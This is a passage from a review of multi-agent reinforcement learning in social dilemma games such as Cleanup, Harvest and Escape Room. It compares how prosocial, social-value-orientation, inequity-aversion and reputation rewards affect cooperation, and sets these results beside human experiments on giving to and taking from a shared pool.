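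A weight of η = 0.5 on concern for others is enough in both Cleanup and Harvest, which is strong evidence that the games do not differ mainly in how much concern they require. A difference in the required weight also cannot explain why guilt helped far more in Cleanup and envy helped far more in Harvest, because it would make one game harder for every social reward.

The games responded differently around the threshold. At s = 0.33, agents already earned 79% of the best total in Clean Up but only 55% in Commons Harvest, where the spread was so large that some groups must have recovered while others had not. Groups in Commons Harvest tend to either save their patches or lose them, whereas cooperation in Clean Up varies partly with how early agents start cleaning.

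The researchers also drew Schelling diagrams for both games. In Commons Harvest, defecting earned more reward than cooperating no matter how many of the others defected, so agents had both greed and fear as motives, whereas Guo and colleagues had found only fear. In Clean Up, the total reward jumped between one cooperator and two, because at least two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution.

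The estimate for Commons Harvest warrants some caution because even the best groups of seven earned less combined than the lone agent did. They would have earned more by leaving six agents idle and letting the seventh harvest. The method finds the point at which more sharing stops improving these learners' results, but those results may be well below the best that seven agents could achieve.

The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma by the researchers' definition. Five agents choose among mushrooms. A red one gives its eater 1 point, a green one gives the group 2 points to share, and a blue one gives 3 points to everyone except the eater. Orange ones destroy red ones. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total, so the game has no meaningful self-interest level.

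Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better by eating green ones, because the others will later eat more green ones too. Agents learned this when they trained with a growing number of partners, but those trained in the full group from the start never did and ate almost nothing but red. An apparent conflict of interests can therefore be simply a failure to learn.

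### Sharing in nine games

Guo and colleagues ran a wider comparison with SocialJax. They set η directly to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, values between the selfish reward and the common one. They also trained agents with the SVO formula at several target angles. The Harvest and Clean Up games had seven agents each.

| Collective return | Selfish | η = 0.25 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.75 | Common reward | SVO 45° | SVO 90° |
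|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 160 | 162 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 68 | 255 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 75 | 310 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 | 72 | 234 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 51 | 1,411 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 416 | 648 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 | 292 | 401 |
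| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 105 | 228 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 | 24 | 53 |

Some sharing helped in every game. In Coop Mining, where agents can mine iron alone for 1 point or gold together for 8 points each, an η of 0.25 was enough. Sharing also improved results in Mushrooms, unlike in the earlier study. The rules differ slightly between the two studies, but these agents also trained without the gradual build-up of partners, so sharing may have compensated for what they had failed to learn.

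In Coins, which has the same scoring as the Coin Game, the results match the payoff arithmetic well. An agent that leaves a coin of its partner's colour gives up 1 point, and the partner ends up 3 points better off, so leaving it is worthwhile if η is above one-third. Returns were poor at η = 0.25 and almost perfect at 0.5.

The same arithmetic does not predict the results in Gift Refinement. An agent that gives away a token loses 1 point and the recipient gets three tokens, so giving should again be worthwhile once η is above one-third. Yet the return kept rising up to the common reward, where it was almost 50% higher than at an η of 0.75. Guo and colleagues suggest that the temptation to free-ride is particularly strong in this game. That isn't evident from the rules of a single gift, and agents may instead be slow to discover the value of gifts, which a larger weight on others makes easier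 to notice.

### When agents share too much

Guo and colleagues measured how much sharing each game requires by finding the smallest η that reached at least 95% of the best return. Clean Up requires 0.5, the Closed and Partnership versions of Harvest require 0.75, and the Open version requires a common reward. There again appears to be a large difference between Harvest and Clean Up.

Much of the difference between Harvest: Open and the other two versions comes from the cutoff. In Harvest: Open, an η of 0.75 gave 393 points, which is 94% of the 420 under the common reward, where the standard deviation was 35. Slightly luckier runs would have put it level with the other two versions. The clearest change in Harvest: Open is between an η of 0.25, where sharing did almost nothing, and 0.5, where the return was four times as high. The earlier estimate of 0.33 to 0.40 for Commons Harvest falls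 inside that range.

The orchard's layout also mattered. In the Closed version, the apples are in two rooms with one entrance each, so a single defector that strips one room still has to find its way into the other. At an η of 0.25, agents there earned 191 points, compared with 70 in the open orchard, although apples regrow by the same rule in both. At low levels of sharing, walls can therefore partly substitute for concern for others.

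In Clean Up, agents did worse when they gave others' rewards more than half the weight of their own. The average return dropped from 1,780 at an η of 0.5 to 970 under the common reward. However, returns varied a lot at η values of 0.5 and 0.75, with standard deviations of 340 and 410. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to harder credit assignment and to lazy agents, which do nothing and still get rewarded.

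Groups with the common reward scored 110 on the measure of cleaning, compared with 107 for groups with the best level of sharing and 9 for selfish groups. Since the first two groups cleaned about equally, the common reward probably lost points because apples grew but were not picked efficiently. An agent has a clearer reason to collect apples when it keeps more of the reward for them.

Results for Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena and Mushrooms also peaked at 0.5, but declined only slightly afterward. Results for the three Harvest games did not decline. A common reward can therefore be the best choice in Harvest but lower the results in Cleanup, even though agents begin to cooperate at similar weights in both. Researchers would miss this if they tested only selfish and common rewards.

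SVO is harder to place on the same scale. A 45° target, which did little in Harvest and Clean Up, was almost perfect in Coins, where taking a partner's coins puts an agent ahead of the partner and a target of equal earnings discourages that. The 0° agents were also closer to spiteful than selfish, because they were penalized for others' earnings. They did much worse than ordinary selfish agents in several games, earning 6 points against 232 in Mushrooms and 23 against 144 in Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena.

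At 90°, SVO agents earned more than agents with a common reward in Clean Up. In Harvest: Open, they earned much less (255 points versus 420) and left more apples uneaten (38 on average versus 24), sparing apples that the group could have eaten.

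## The same preferences tested in three dilemmas

Studies of Cleanup and Harvest have used different algorithms, maps and tuning methods, so it is often hard to tell whether a social reward failed because of the dilemma or because of how the experiment was set up. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues reduced this problem by testing a prosocial reward, social value orientation and inequity aversion with the same learning algorithm in three games. Agents must contribute labour in Clean Up, show restraint in Commons Harvest, and, in Escape Room, some must volunteer to give up some reward.

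### The rules of Escape Room

At every step, five agents each choose between staying put, pulling a lever and going to a door. Pulling the lever costs 1 point. If at least three agents pull in the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door earns 10 points. An episode lasts at most five steps. The group does best when three agents pull and the other two leave, for a total of

2 × 10 − 3 × 1 = 17.

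Yang, Li and colleagues introduced the game in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) to study agents that learn to reward each other for helping. If M of N agents must pull, the highest possible total is 10(N − M) − M. That is 28 in the easier version used in *IQ-Flow* (2023), where only two of the five agents must pull.

| Other agents pulling | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
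| Points for pulling | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Points for going to the door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An agent never gains from its own pull. If all five agents pull, each loses a point, which is worse than if nobody had pulled. So if pulling counts as cooperating, Escape Room fails the first condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, which is that agents must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects. The group has to divide the roles, and the pullers benefit only if the roles rotate between episodes. With perfect rotation, each agent would average 3.4 points per episode.

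Concern for others gives an agent a reason to pull only when exactly two others are pulling, because its pull then earns the two agents at the door a total of 20 points. If fewer than two others are pulling, its effort is wasted. Agents can still discover the benefit easily, because if all five choose at random, somebody gets through the open door in about 14% of steps, and so in just over half of five-step episodes.

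### Results with the others' true rewards

The agents learned independently with PPO and could see the whole map. Escape Room and Clean Up each had five agents, and Commons Harvest had seven. The social rewards used smoothed records of every agent's recent points. For SVO, Mohamed and colleagues used the blended formula described earlier, not the penalty on the reward angle.

They chose the weights for each game using three training runs, then trained eight new groups with those weights. The table shows the average over the eight groups, with 95% confidence intervals.

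| Collective return | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 ± 0.4 | 248 ± 198 | 211 ± 2 |
| Prosocial | 17.0 ± 0.0 | 1,530 ± 289 | 657 ± 86 |
| SVO | 14.9 ± 5.0 | 1,405 ± 316 | 744 ± 128 |
| Inequity aversion | 17.0 ± 0.0 | 964 ± 107 | −1,935 ± 4,576 |

The prosocial reward and SVO both beat the selfish baseline in all three games. The two methods' intervals overlap in every game, so it is unclear which is better. SVO's average in Escape Room matches what seven perfect runs and one run with no escape would give.

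Inequity aversion carried over from Escape Room to Clean Up but failed in Commons Harvest. The interval there is so wide that the average probably doesn't describe a typical group. One run at about −15,500 and seven runs near zero would produce almost exactly this average and interval. Each successful fine removes 51 points in total, so a return of −15,500 would take about 300 fines in a single episode. Mohamed and colleagues report that the agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, which fits this pattern. Even the groups that did not fire would then have earned less than selfish agents, who still ate the available apples.

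### Envy and fines in Harvest

This experiment differed in many ways from the 2018 one, in which envy helped a great deal in Harvest, so the failure may not contradict the earlier result.

| | Hughes and colleagues | Mohamed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 7 |
| Map | The original 2018 layout | 16 by 38 cells |
| What an agent sees | 15 by 15 cells | The whole map |
| Algorithm | A3C | PPO |
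| Penalties | Guilt and envy separately | Both in one formula |
| Agents with the penalties | From one to all five | All seven |
| Tuning | Best weights from a sweep | Weights chosen on three runs, then tested on eight new ones |

The later experiment is therefore not a replication. It does show that envy is not a dependable solution for commons dilemmas.

Mohamed and colleagues explain that envy gives an agent a reason to fire at anyone who is ahead, and true rewards make that lead visible at every step. The formula also suggests that one shot could start a long fight, because a fine lowers the target's record by 50 points and puts it far behind all six of the others. If the target is envious too, it now has a strong reason to fire back. A selfish target has no such reason, so a single envious agent could police a selfish group without starting a fight. This is probably only part of the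 explanation, because in 2018 envy also helped groups with more than one envious agent.

The type of punishment may also matter. In the version of Harvest used by Demir and colleagues, the beam removes its target for 25 steps but takes no points away. A removed agent misses some apples but does not suddenly fall 50 points behind. When the researchers trained groups of ten in which half the agents had a wider beam, inequity aversion raised returns, made the harvest more sustainable and reduced conflict compared with selfish learning. However, they also used a different learning algorithm, so the beam may not be the only cause.

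The SVO agents had a different problem. When half of them earned more per apple than the rest, both types fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of play. The low earners were apparently aiming at high earners to narrow the gap, whether or not those agents had overharvested.

### Guilt in Clean Up and Escape Room

In Clean Up, the difficulty came from guilt, the penalty for being ahead. A cleaner counts as poor based on its recent rewards, even when apples are about to grow for it, and agents with strong guilt stopped eating.

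Guilt worked perfectly in Escape Room, where the best weights were 1 for guilt and 0 for envy. This may be because volunteers lose points there. Suppose two agents have just pulled the lever and a third has stayed put. The third agent leads each of them by 1 point, so it loses 2/4 = 0.5 points to guilt at every step, or up to 2.5 over five steps. It would have lost 1 point by pulling the lever.

An agent that feels guilt also still has a small reason to escape. If it earns 10 points, it leads each of the three pullers by 11, so guilt subtracts 33/4 = 8.25 points and leaves it with 1.75. If the weight on guilt were above about 1.2, guilt would cancel the gain.

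Cleaning takes time, but the agent loses no points. Guilt therefore has no effect in Clean Up until an agent eats an apple, whereas in Escape Room it takes effect as soon as an agent pulls the lever. This explanation follows from Mohamed and colleagues' formula and weights, but they did not test it.

### Estimating the others' rewards

Outside a simulation, agents can rarely read each other's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues therefore also trained agents that had to estimate them:

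1. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next.
2. It applies the same prediction to what another agent saw and did. The result is the reward it would have earned in the other agent's place.
3. It uses these estimates in the social reward instead of the true values.

This works because an eaten apple or a pulled lever is worth the same to every agent, and because each agent's view is centred on itself. An agent that only cleans might forget what eating an apple looks like, so each agent also retrains on up to 2,048 stored steps in which it earned or lost points. The method still needs a lot of information, since every agent receives the others' observations and actions during training.

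The agents could use the estimates either to add the social term to their reward, as usual, or to change the policy update. PPO makes an action more likely if the agent then does better than expected. The modified update also counts how much better than expected the other agents do, according to the agent's own estimates.

The prosocial preference did better in the policy update than in the reward in Escape Room and Harvest. SVO earned more in the reward: 1,357 points in Clean Up, 280 in Harvest and, with an added estimate of future points, about half of the best total in Escape Room. The table below gives its scores in the policy update. Inequity aversion also worked better in the reward, together with the estimate of future points. In the policy update, being ahead changed how much weight the agent gave to each agent's results, but the agent was not penalized for it.

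| Collective return with estimated rewards | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial, in the policy update | 15.7 ± 3.0 | 1,286 ± 141 | 416 ± 86 |
| SVO, in the policy update | 4.7 ± 8.2 | 1,205 ± 39 | 213 ± 6 |
| Inequity aversion, in the reward with a look-ahead | 17.0 ± 0.0 | 1,353 ± 93 | 271 ± 66 |

In Harvest, prosocial agents with estimated rewards earned about twice as much as selfish agents. They ate their apples at step 195 on average, compared with step 46 for selfish agents. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that when an agent strips a patch, it estimates that the others are now in worse positions, so the action gets less credit. The estimates were weakest in this game, partly because the 50-point fine dominated what the agents learned to predict.

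The inequity-averse agents no longer engaged in mass fining. However, their tuned weight on envy was also lower, which gave them less reason to fire, so this result does not show that estimated rewards are safer.

In another test in Clean Up, two of the five agents got 2 points per apple while the others got 1. The others then misestimated those two agents' rewards, but with inequity aversion the poorest agent still got 224 points, compared with 117 when agents saw the true rewards.

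### Looking ahead

To correct the misjudgement of cleaners, Mohamed and colleagues added expected future points to each agent's record:

standing = record + w × V, with w = (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ).

Here V is what the judging agent would expect to earn from the other agent's position. The weight w puts steady future earnings on the same scale as steady past earnings. With γ at 0.99 and the smoothing factor γλ at 0.975, w is 0.4.

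Suppose an eater has a record of 10 and can expect 5 more points, while a cleaner has a record of 0 and can expect 20. Their standings are 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 12 and 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 4. If both could expect the same number of points, the gap would stay at 10. The look-ahead therefore helps only when the cleaner can expect more points than the eater. Mohamed and colleagues did not directly test whether this happened in their groups.

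With five agents in Clean Up, the look-ahead doubled the return of inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards. The group earned 1,353 points, about 12% less than the prosocial group with true rewards, but every agent ate about a fifth of the apples. The cleaning was also divided fairly evenly, with the two lowest-earning agents doing 51% of it, compared with 40% under an equal split.

The look-ahead was less useful for prosocial agents. When the social term was in their reward, they collected about 300 fewer apples in Clean Up with the look-ahead than without it. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the look-ahead rewarded agents for benefits to others that had not happened yet. In Escape Room, though, prosocial agents that used estimates in their reward earned nothing without the look-ahead. If nobody reaches an open door, no agent has a gain to care about. Inequity-averse agents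 did not need the look-ahead there, perhaps because the penalty for pulling was enough to produce guilt.

### When agents see only part of the map

The look-ahead had the opposite effect when each agent saw only the 15-by-15 window around itself. These are the returns of inequity-averse agents in Clean Up:

| | Without look-ahead | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 573 | 0 |
| Estimated rewards | 111 | 0 |

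Poor reward estimates cannot explain the collapse, because it happened with true rewards too. The estimates were also still accurate, correlating with the true values at 0.98 to 0.99.

Mohamed and colleagues attribute the poor result to errors in the agents' estimates of future points. An agent has to judge another agent's prospects from a view of a different part of the map, which it may never have learned to evaluate. The errors make it see false gaps between its own prospects and the other agent's, and an agent with guilt then gives up apples to close them. Agents with a memory of earlier observations recovered to only about 400 points.

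Looking ahead can work with a limited view if it does not depend on such guesses. The pairs that Wei and colleagues trained also saw 15-by-15 windows, but their social reward used the points each agent actually later earned. The training program can calculate these after recording what happened.

The prosocial policy update tolerated errors much better. In Clean Up, agents using it earned about 1,280 points with the small window, roughly the same as with the full map, and 1,725 when they also had memory. In Harvest, they earned 646 without memory, while selfish agents earned 187. The small-window groups all trained for 7 million steps instead of 5 million, so their scores are not directly comparable with the full-map results.

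### Who gets the points

Mohamed and colleagues also measured Nash welfare, a geometric mean that is higher when returns are larger and more equal. In Clean Up and Harvest, they counted negative returns as zero, added 1 to each agent's return, took the geometric mean and subtracted 1. If five agents earn 300 each, Nash welfare is 300. If four earn 375 and the fifth earns nothing, it drops to about 114, although the total is the same and the equality score is still 0.8. The logarithmic reward used by Xu and colleagues is closely related, because maximising the sum of logarithms also maximises the product of the returns.

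| | Collective return | Poorest agent | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean Up** | | | |
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 37 |
| Prosocial, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |
| **Commons Harvest** | | | |
| Selfish | 211 | 28 | 30 |
| Prosocial, true rewards | 657 | 1 | 6 |
| SVO, true rewards | 744 | 3 | 27 |
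| Prosocial, estimates in the policy update | 416 | 9 | 36 |
| Control that ignores the others | 302 | 31 | 42 |

The prosocial group in Clean Up split into cleaners and eaters, much as the altruists had in 2020, and its poorest agent earned nothing. In Harvest, the prosocial group collected 657 apples, about three times as many as the selfish group, which stripped the orchard. But one prosocial agent took about 560 of them, and the other six averaged about 16 each, compared with 30 for the selfish agents.

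Most of these agents stopped competing for apples rather than learning to harvest together in moderation. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* also found that Commons Harvest yields the most with a single harvester. Guo and colleagues saw an extreme form of this withdrawal with SVO, in which agents sometimes ate no apples and still scored high on the measure of restraint.

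The control in the last row of the table is SVO with a target angle of 0°. In the blended formula, this adds a multiple of the agent's own recent rewards to its current reward, so the agent learns nothing about the others from the added term. The control agents still earned 43% more than the selfish agents, with the highest Nash welfare and the highest reward for the poorest agent of any method in Harvest. Rescaling the reward may change how strongly PPO favours profitable actions over random exploration, which could affect how quickly the agents strip the orchard.

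A small gain in Harvest is therefore weak evidence for a social preference. Inequity aversion with estimated rewards and a look-ahead earned 271 points, less than the control. Hughes and colleagues found in 2018 that guilt helped slightly in Harvest, but they had no such control. Rescaling alone is unlikely to explain the large gains from the prosocial reward and SVO when they used true rewards.

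In each successful group in Escape Room, the same two agents always escaped and the same three always pulled. To spread the burden, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated returns from past episodes. An agent that had been ahead then got less reward for further gains. With this record, inequity-averse groups earned 13.1 points per episode instead of 17, but the poorest agent gained 1.3 points instead of losing 1.

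The lost points came from poor coordination, because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each agent pulled the lever at the first step about 35% of the time, and exactly three pulled in 18% of episodes, the rate independent choices would produce. In tests with prosocial agents, it did not help to show them how far ahead they had been or to give them a shared record of true returns.

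### The effect of group size

The results for inequity aversion in Clean Up changed a great deal with the number of agents:

| Collective return in Clean Up | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial, true rewards | 1,010 ± 19 | 1,530 ± 289 | 2,609 ± 298 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 820 ± 37 | 964 ± 107 | 345 ± 296 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates and look-ahead | 664 ± 213 | 1,353 ± 93 | 1,006 ± 133 |

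The prosocial groups earned the most at every size, but their poorest agent always earned nothing. With seven agents, inequity-averse groups using estimated rewards earned 1,069 points without the look-ahead, about the same as with it, so the look-ahead's large benefit with five agents may not extend to other group sizes.

Mohamed and colleagues suggest that inequity aversion with true rewards declines in larger groups because each agent can fall behind more others, and true rewards exaggerate every comparison. They have not tested this. The formula divides by the number of other agents, so extra comparisons do not by themselves increase the penalty. With seven agents, the guilt weight was also lower for true rewards (0.03) than for estimates (0.1), so part of the difference in results may come from tuning.

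In Escape Room, inequity aversion with true rewards earned 3.8 of a possible 45 points with ten agents. With estimated rewards, it reached the best possible total in groups of three to twelve. The prosocial policy update averages over all the other agents, so each one's gain counts for less as the group grows. It earned 31 points with ten agents and none with twelve.

Harvest became much harder when Mohamed and colleagues raised the number of agents from seven to nine. The total reward fell to −12,818 under inequity aversion with true rewards, and it was also negative under the prosocial reward (−2,268) and SVO (−1,720). Only fines can make the total negative, and a prosocial agent has no reason to fire at the others. Envy therefore cannot be the only cause of fighting when Harvest is crowded.

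## Reputation in Cleanup, and people who give or refrain from taking

Guilt, envy and SVO are all calculated from agents' points, so they don't distinguish an agent that has just spent a hundred steps cleaning from any other agent with few points. A social reward could instead count the cleaning itself. Hughes and colleagues (2025) designed such a reward as a model of reputation and compared agents that had it with 120 people playing Clean Up.

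### People playing Clean Up

The participants, whose average age was 21.5, completed six tutorials on moving, eating apples, cleaning and fining. They then formed 24 groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes, seven in each of two conditions. Half the groups started with one condition and half with the other. Players earned half a penny per point.

In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other four players all looked the same, and each player saw only their own bar.

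| Average per group and episode | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 1,227 | 982 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Territoriality score | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Anonymous groups earned 80% as much as identifiable ones, and far more than the roughly 550 apples that a group of five "defectors" ate. The drop was therefore moderate, although Hughes and colleagues conclude that anonymity destroys cooperation.

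Most of the gain came from extra cleaning. Each member cleaned for about 79 steps per episode when identifiable and 67 when anonymous. Across groups, each additional step of cleaning per member was associated with 3.7 more apples per member, so 12 more steps would add about 220 apples per group, close to the actual difference of 245 points. The dilemma appeared within groups, where a player who cleaned one step more than the group average ate about one fewer apple than average.

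There is less evidence that people took turns. The turn-taking score is based on the order in which players enter the river. It is 0 if one player makes every trip, and 1 if others always make at least four trips between one player's trips. Five players who entered at random, each equally often, would score about 0.59, so the anonymous groups were at about the level of chance and the identifiable groups were barely above it. Players also did not divide the river into territories, which would have pushed the other score towards 1.

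Unlike the anonymous condition, the identifiable condition let players recognise one another and see how much everyone else was cleaning. Questionnaire answers suggest that being watched mattered. On a seven-point scale, players' concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one. But 94% also said they had paid attention to the five bars showing how much each player cleaned, so some may have cleaned more because they saw others doing so. Testing groups whose players had different colours but no bars would separate the two effects.

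### A reward for keeping up with the others' cleaning

The agents' intrinsic reward has the same form as guilt and envy, with cleaning in place of points:

intrinsic reward = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's record of recent cleaning and c̄ is the group average. A record shrinks by 3% at every step and grows by 1 whenever the agent cleans. The weight α, on having cleaned less than average, lies between 2.4 and 3.0. The weight β, on having cleaned more, lies between 0.16 and 0.20. Falling behind therefore costs about 15 times as much as getting ahead by the same amount. (In this formula α acts as a kind of guilt about shirking, and β as resentment of doing other people's work.)

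Suppose nobody has cleaned recently and one agent then removes some waste. Its record rises to 1 and the group average to 0.2. With α at 2.7 and β at 0.18, each of the other four loses 0.54 points at that step, while the cleaner loses 0.14.

This signal arrives as soon as somebody cleans, whereas guilt over points arises only after apples have grown and somebody has eaten them. Mohamed and colleagues' guilty agents could also escape their penalty by giving up apples, but that doesn't work here because eating less doesn't raise an agent's cleaning record.

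The reward still gives no agent a reason to clean first. If nobody cleans, nobody is below average, and the first agent to clean receives a small penalty. Training episodes began with a dirty river and an empty orchard, so the first cleaning had to happen by chance. By the end of training, the intrinsic rewards were small compared with the rewards from apples. Hughes and colleagues therefore think the reward mainly helps the population discover cleaning.

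They trained 120 agents for each condition. In the anonymous condition, they added heavy noise to the cleaning records that the agents observed. They then tested 24 groups per condition, starting each episode with a clean river, as in the human experiment.

| | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Change for agents | Change for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 604 | 339 | +78% | +25% |
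| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | +41% | +18% |
| Turn-taking score | 0.75 | 0.56 | +0.19 | +0.04 |
| Territoriality score | 0.42 | 0.58 | −0.16 | −0.06 |

The totals for people and agents are not comparable, because the human episodes lasted twice as long and used different rates of pollution and apple growth. The changes go in the same direction for people and agents on all four measures, but they are much larger for the agents.

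The match in cleaning is a weak test of the model because the noise distorts the quantity the reward depends on. Turn-taking is a better test because nothing in the formula directly rewards it. The agents rotated well above chance, but people hardly did. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turns are easier to learn than territories, because a cleaner returning to the orchard is a reliable sign that the river will soon fill up, while agents wandering at random almost never keep to five separate areas. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) had already reported the same experiment and model, so the two papers are one piece of evidence.

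Hughes and colleagues also argue that inequity aversion, SVO and social influence would not predict the effect of anonymity, because those rewards don't depend on who is who. But the reputation formula doesn't either, since it needs only the agent's own record and the group average. Human reputation does depend on identity, because other people have to know whose work they are looking at.

### What would count as a contribution in Harvest

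The reputation reward requires a visible act that a program can count and credit to one agent. In Clean Up, the designers chose cleaning as that act. Hughes and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their agents all start with a shared standard that cleaning counts. They tested the reward only in that game. Using it in Harvest would require choosing a new act to count, but restraint leaves little to observe.

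| What the record could count | What would go wrong |
|---|---|
| Apples the agent leaves uneaten | An agent that stands idle in a corner gets the best reputation |
| Apples the agent eats | Careful picking from a dense patch looks as bad as stripping a sparse one |
| Last apples the agent eats | Every record fades to zero once the orchard is dead |
| Last apples the agent reaches but spares | An agent can gain credit by hovering, and another may eat the apple anyway |

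In HarvestPatch, McKee and colleagues used a measure like the last one to describe how agents behaved, but not to reward them. The measure works best there because the patches are separate, so it is clear which apple is the last in a patch.

Counting how many of a patch's last apples each agent eats seems the most practical choice, because eating is visible and can be traced to one agent. The record would then list offences instead of contributions. An agent that held back would lower the group's average number of offences and so put pressure on the others, much as the first cleaner does in Clean Up. But the pressure might come too late, because a patch with no apples left stays empty for the rest of the episode, whereas a dirty river can always be cleaned. Also, if five agents strip the orchard equally fast, their records are equally bad and none of them receives a penalty.

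Agents might instead learn what to approve of from what others punish. Hughes and colleagues mention this as a way to avoid building in a standard of approval, but warn that it could also produce arbitrary rules.

### Giving to a pool and taking from one

Psychologists and economists have long compared how people behave in two simpler games. In a give-some game, players pay into a shared pool, and in a take-some game, they withdraw from one. Give-some games resemble Cleanup and take-some games resemble Harvest, except that they have no maps and players don't need to learn what the actions do.

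Balliet and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.30 between SVO and cooperation across 82 studies. The correlation was 0.29 in give-some games and 0.22 in take-some games. Payment made a larger difference, with a correlation of 0.23 when participants earned money and 0.39 when they did not.

A larger analysis found a similar gap. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, combined results on many personality traits from 590 documents. The supplemental materials to *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* list the correlations with cooperation separately for each game, adjusted for measurement error:

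| Trait | Public goods game | Commons dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Social value orientation | 0.25 (66 samples) | 0.18 (29 samples) |
| Inequity aversion | 0.13 (3 samples) | Too few samples |
| Tendency to trust | 0.16 (59 samples) | 0.01 (5 samples) |
| Impulsivity | 0.01 (5 samples) | −0.18 (4 samples) |

SVO thus predicts cooperation in both games, but only weakly, accounting for about 6% of the variation between people in public goods games and 3% in commons dilemmas. The second analysis does not independently confirm the first, because it drew on the same studies and the two share an author.

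The gap could also arise without any effect of giving versus taking, if the conflict between individual and group interests was milder in the commons experiments. In prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, the correlation with SVO was 0.33 when that conflict was strong and 0.26 when it was weak, a difference as large as the one between the two kinds of game.

Trust made no detectable difference in the commons dilemma. This is unexpected, because restraint achieves little if others take what one leaves, so trust should matter more there than in a public goods game. The results for impulsivity fit Harvest better, since impulsive people cooperated less in the commons dilemma but not in the public goods game. Both commons results come from fewer than 450 people.

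Fewer than three samples cover inequity aversion in commons dilemmas, which is too few for the most important test of guilt and envy: whether they work differently there in people, as they did in the 2018 agents. Envy has enough samples only in the prisoner's dilemma, where envious people cooperated slightly less (−0.12). This agrees with the two-player arithmetic, in which envy can only make cooperation harder.

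### The same payoffs in different words

Correlations from separate studies cannot show whether giving and taking differ when everything else is equal. *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (Andreoni, 1994) tested this directly in an experiment. Eighty economics students played ten rounds in groups of five, which changed after each round. Each round, players divided 60 tokens between a private account and a group account.

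Half the players read that a token in the group account would earn half a cent for every member, and a token in the private account would earn one cent for its owner. The other half read that a token in the private account would earn its owner one cent but cost each of the other four half a cent. To balance this, these players received 120 cents automatically in each round. Either way, each player earned 150 cents if everybody cooperated fully and 60 cents if nobody did.

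| | Described as helping others | Described as harming others |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the group account, all rounds | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Tokens in the group account, first round | 47.5% | 27.8% |
| Tokens in the group account, last round | 20.9% | 1.0% |
| Players contributing nothing, average round | 34.5% | 63.5% |

Misunderstanding probably didn't cause the result, because all but one of the players later answered questions about the payoffs correctly. Andreoni concludes that people enjoy doing good more than they enjoy not doing harm. Concern for others' earnings cannot explain the result, since each combination of choices led to the same earnings under both descriptions.

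Some later experiments on groups found no difference between giving and taking, and others found more cooperation when people take. Andreoni's finding that people cooperate less in a commons therefore does not hold generally.

Even if it were, it could not explain the difference between Cleanup and Harvest. A prosocial reward, guilt, envy and SVO are all calculated from points, so an agent would get the same reward under both of Andreoni's descriptions. Giving and not taking can have equal payoffs, as in the self-interest calculation, and an agent that never sees the descriptions has no other reason to treat them differently.

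### What people know before they start

People learned from tutorials that cleaning makes apples grow. Their groups did not improve significantly between the first and last episodes of either condition, so the experiment mostly measured how they chose to use what they already knew. The agents had to discover the effect of cleaning themselves, and each trained for 100 million steps, or 100,000 episodes.

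This difference may explain why people needed so little encouragement. Murphy and colleagues' test puts people who value both payoffs equally near 45°, but agents with a 45° target earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Anonymous human groups earned 982 points, and they are unlikely to have been full of people with targets of 75°. Hughes and colleagues did not measure the players' SVO, and the human version tolerated more pollution, since apples grew at the full rate until pollution reached 30%. Still, the selfish agents in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* also kept cleaning in groups of seven once they had learned to do it alone.

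Human experiments are therefore more useful for studying incentives than for predicting which social reward will help an untrained agent. A reward that barely increases cooperation among informed people could still help agents a great deal if it leads them to try cleaning. Conversely, concern for others may lead people who know that an orchard can die to hold back from the first minute, while an agent with the same concern has to see many orchards die before that concern can affect what it eats.

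## Features of a dilemma that decide the outcome

Cleanup and Harvest differ in many ways, so when guilt works in one game and fails in the other, almost any of those differences could be the cause. The cleanest test would change one feature and keep the rest of the game the same. A few experiments do this, though mostly with selfish agents. Results from other games and other kinds of agents provide some of the missing evidence.

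### Acting and refraining

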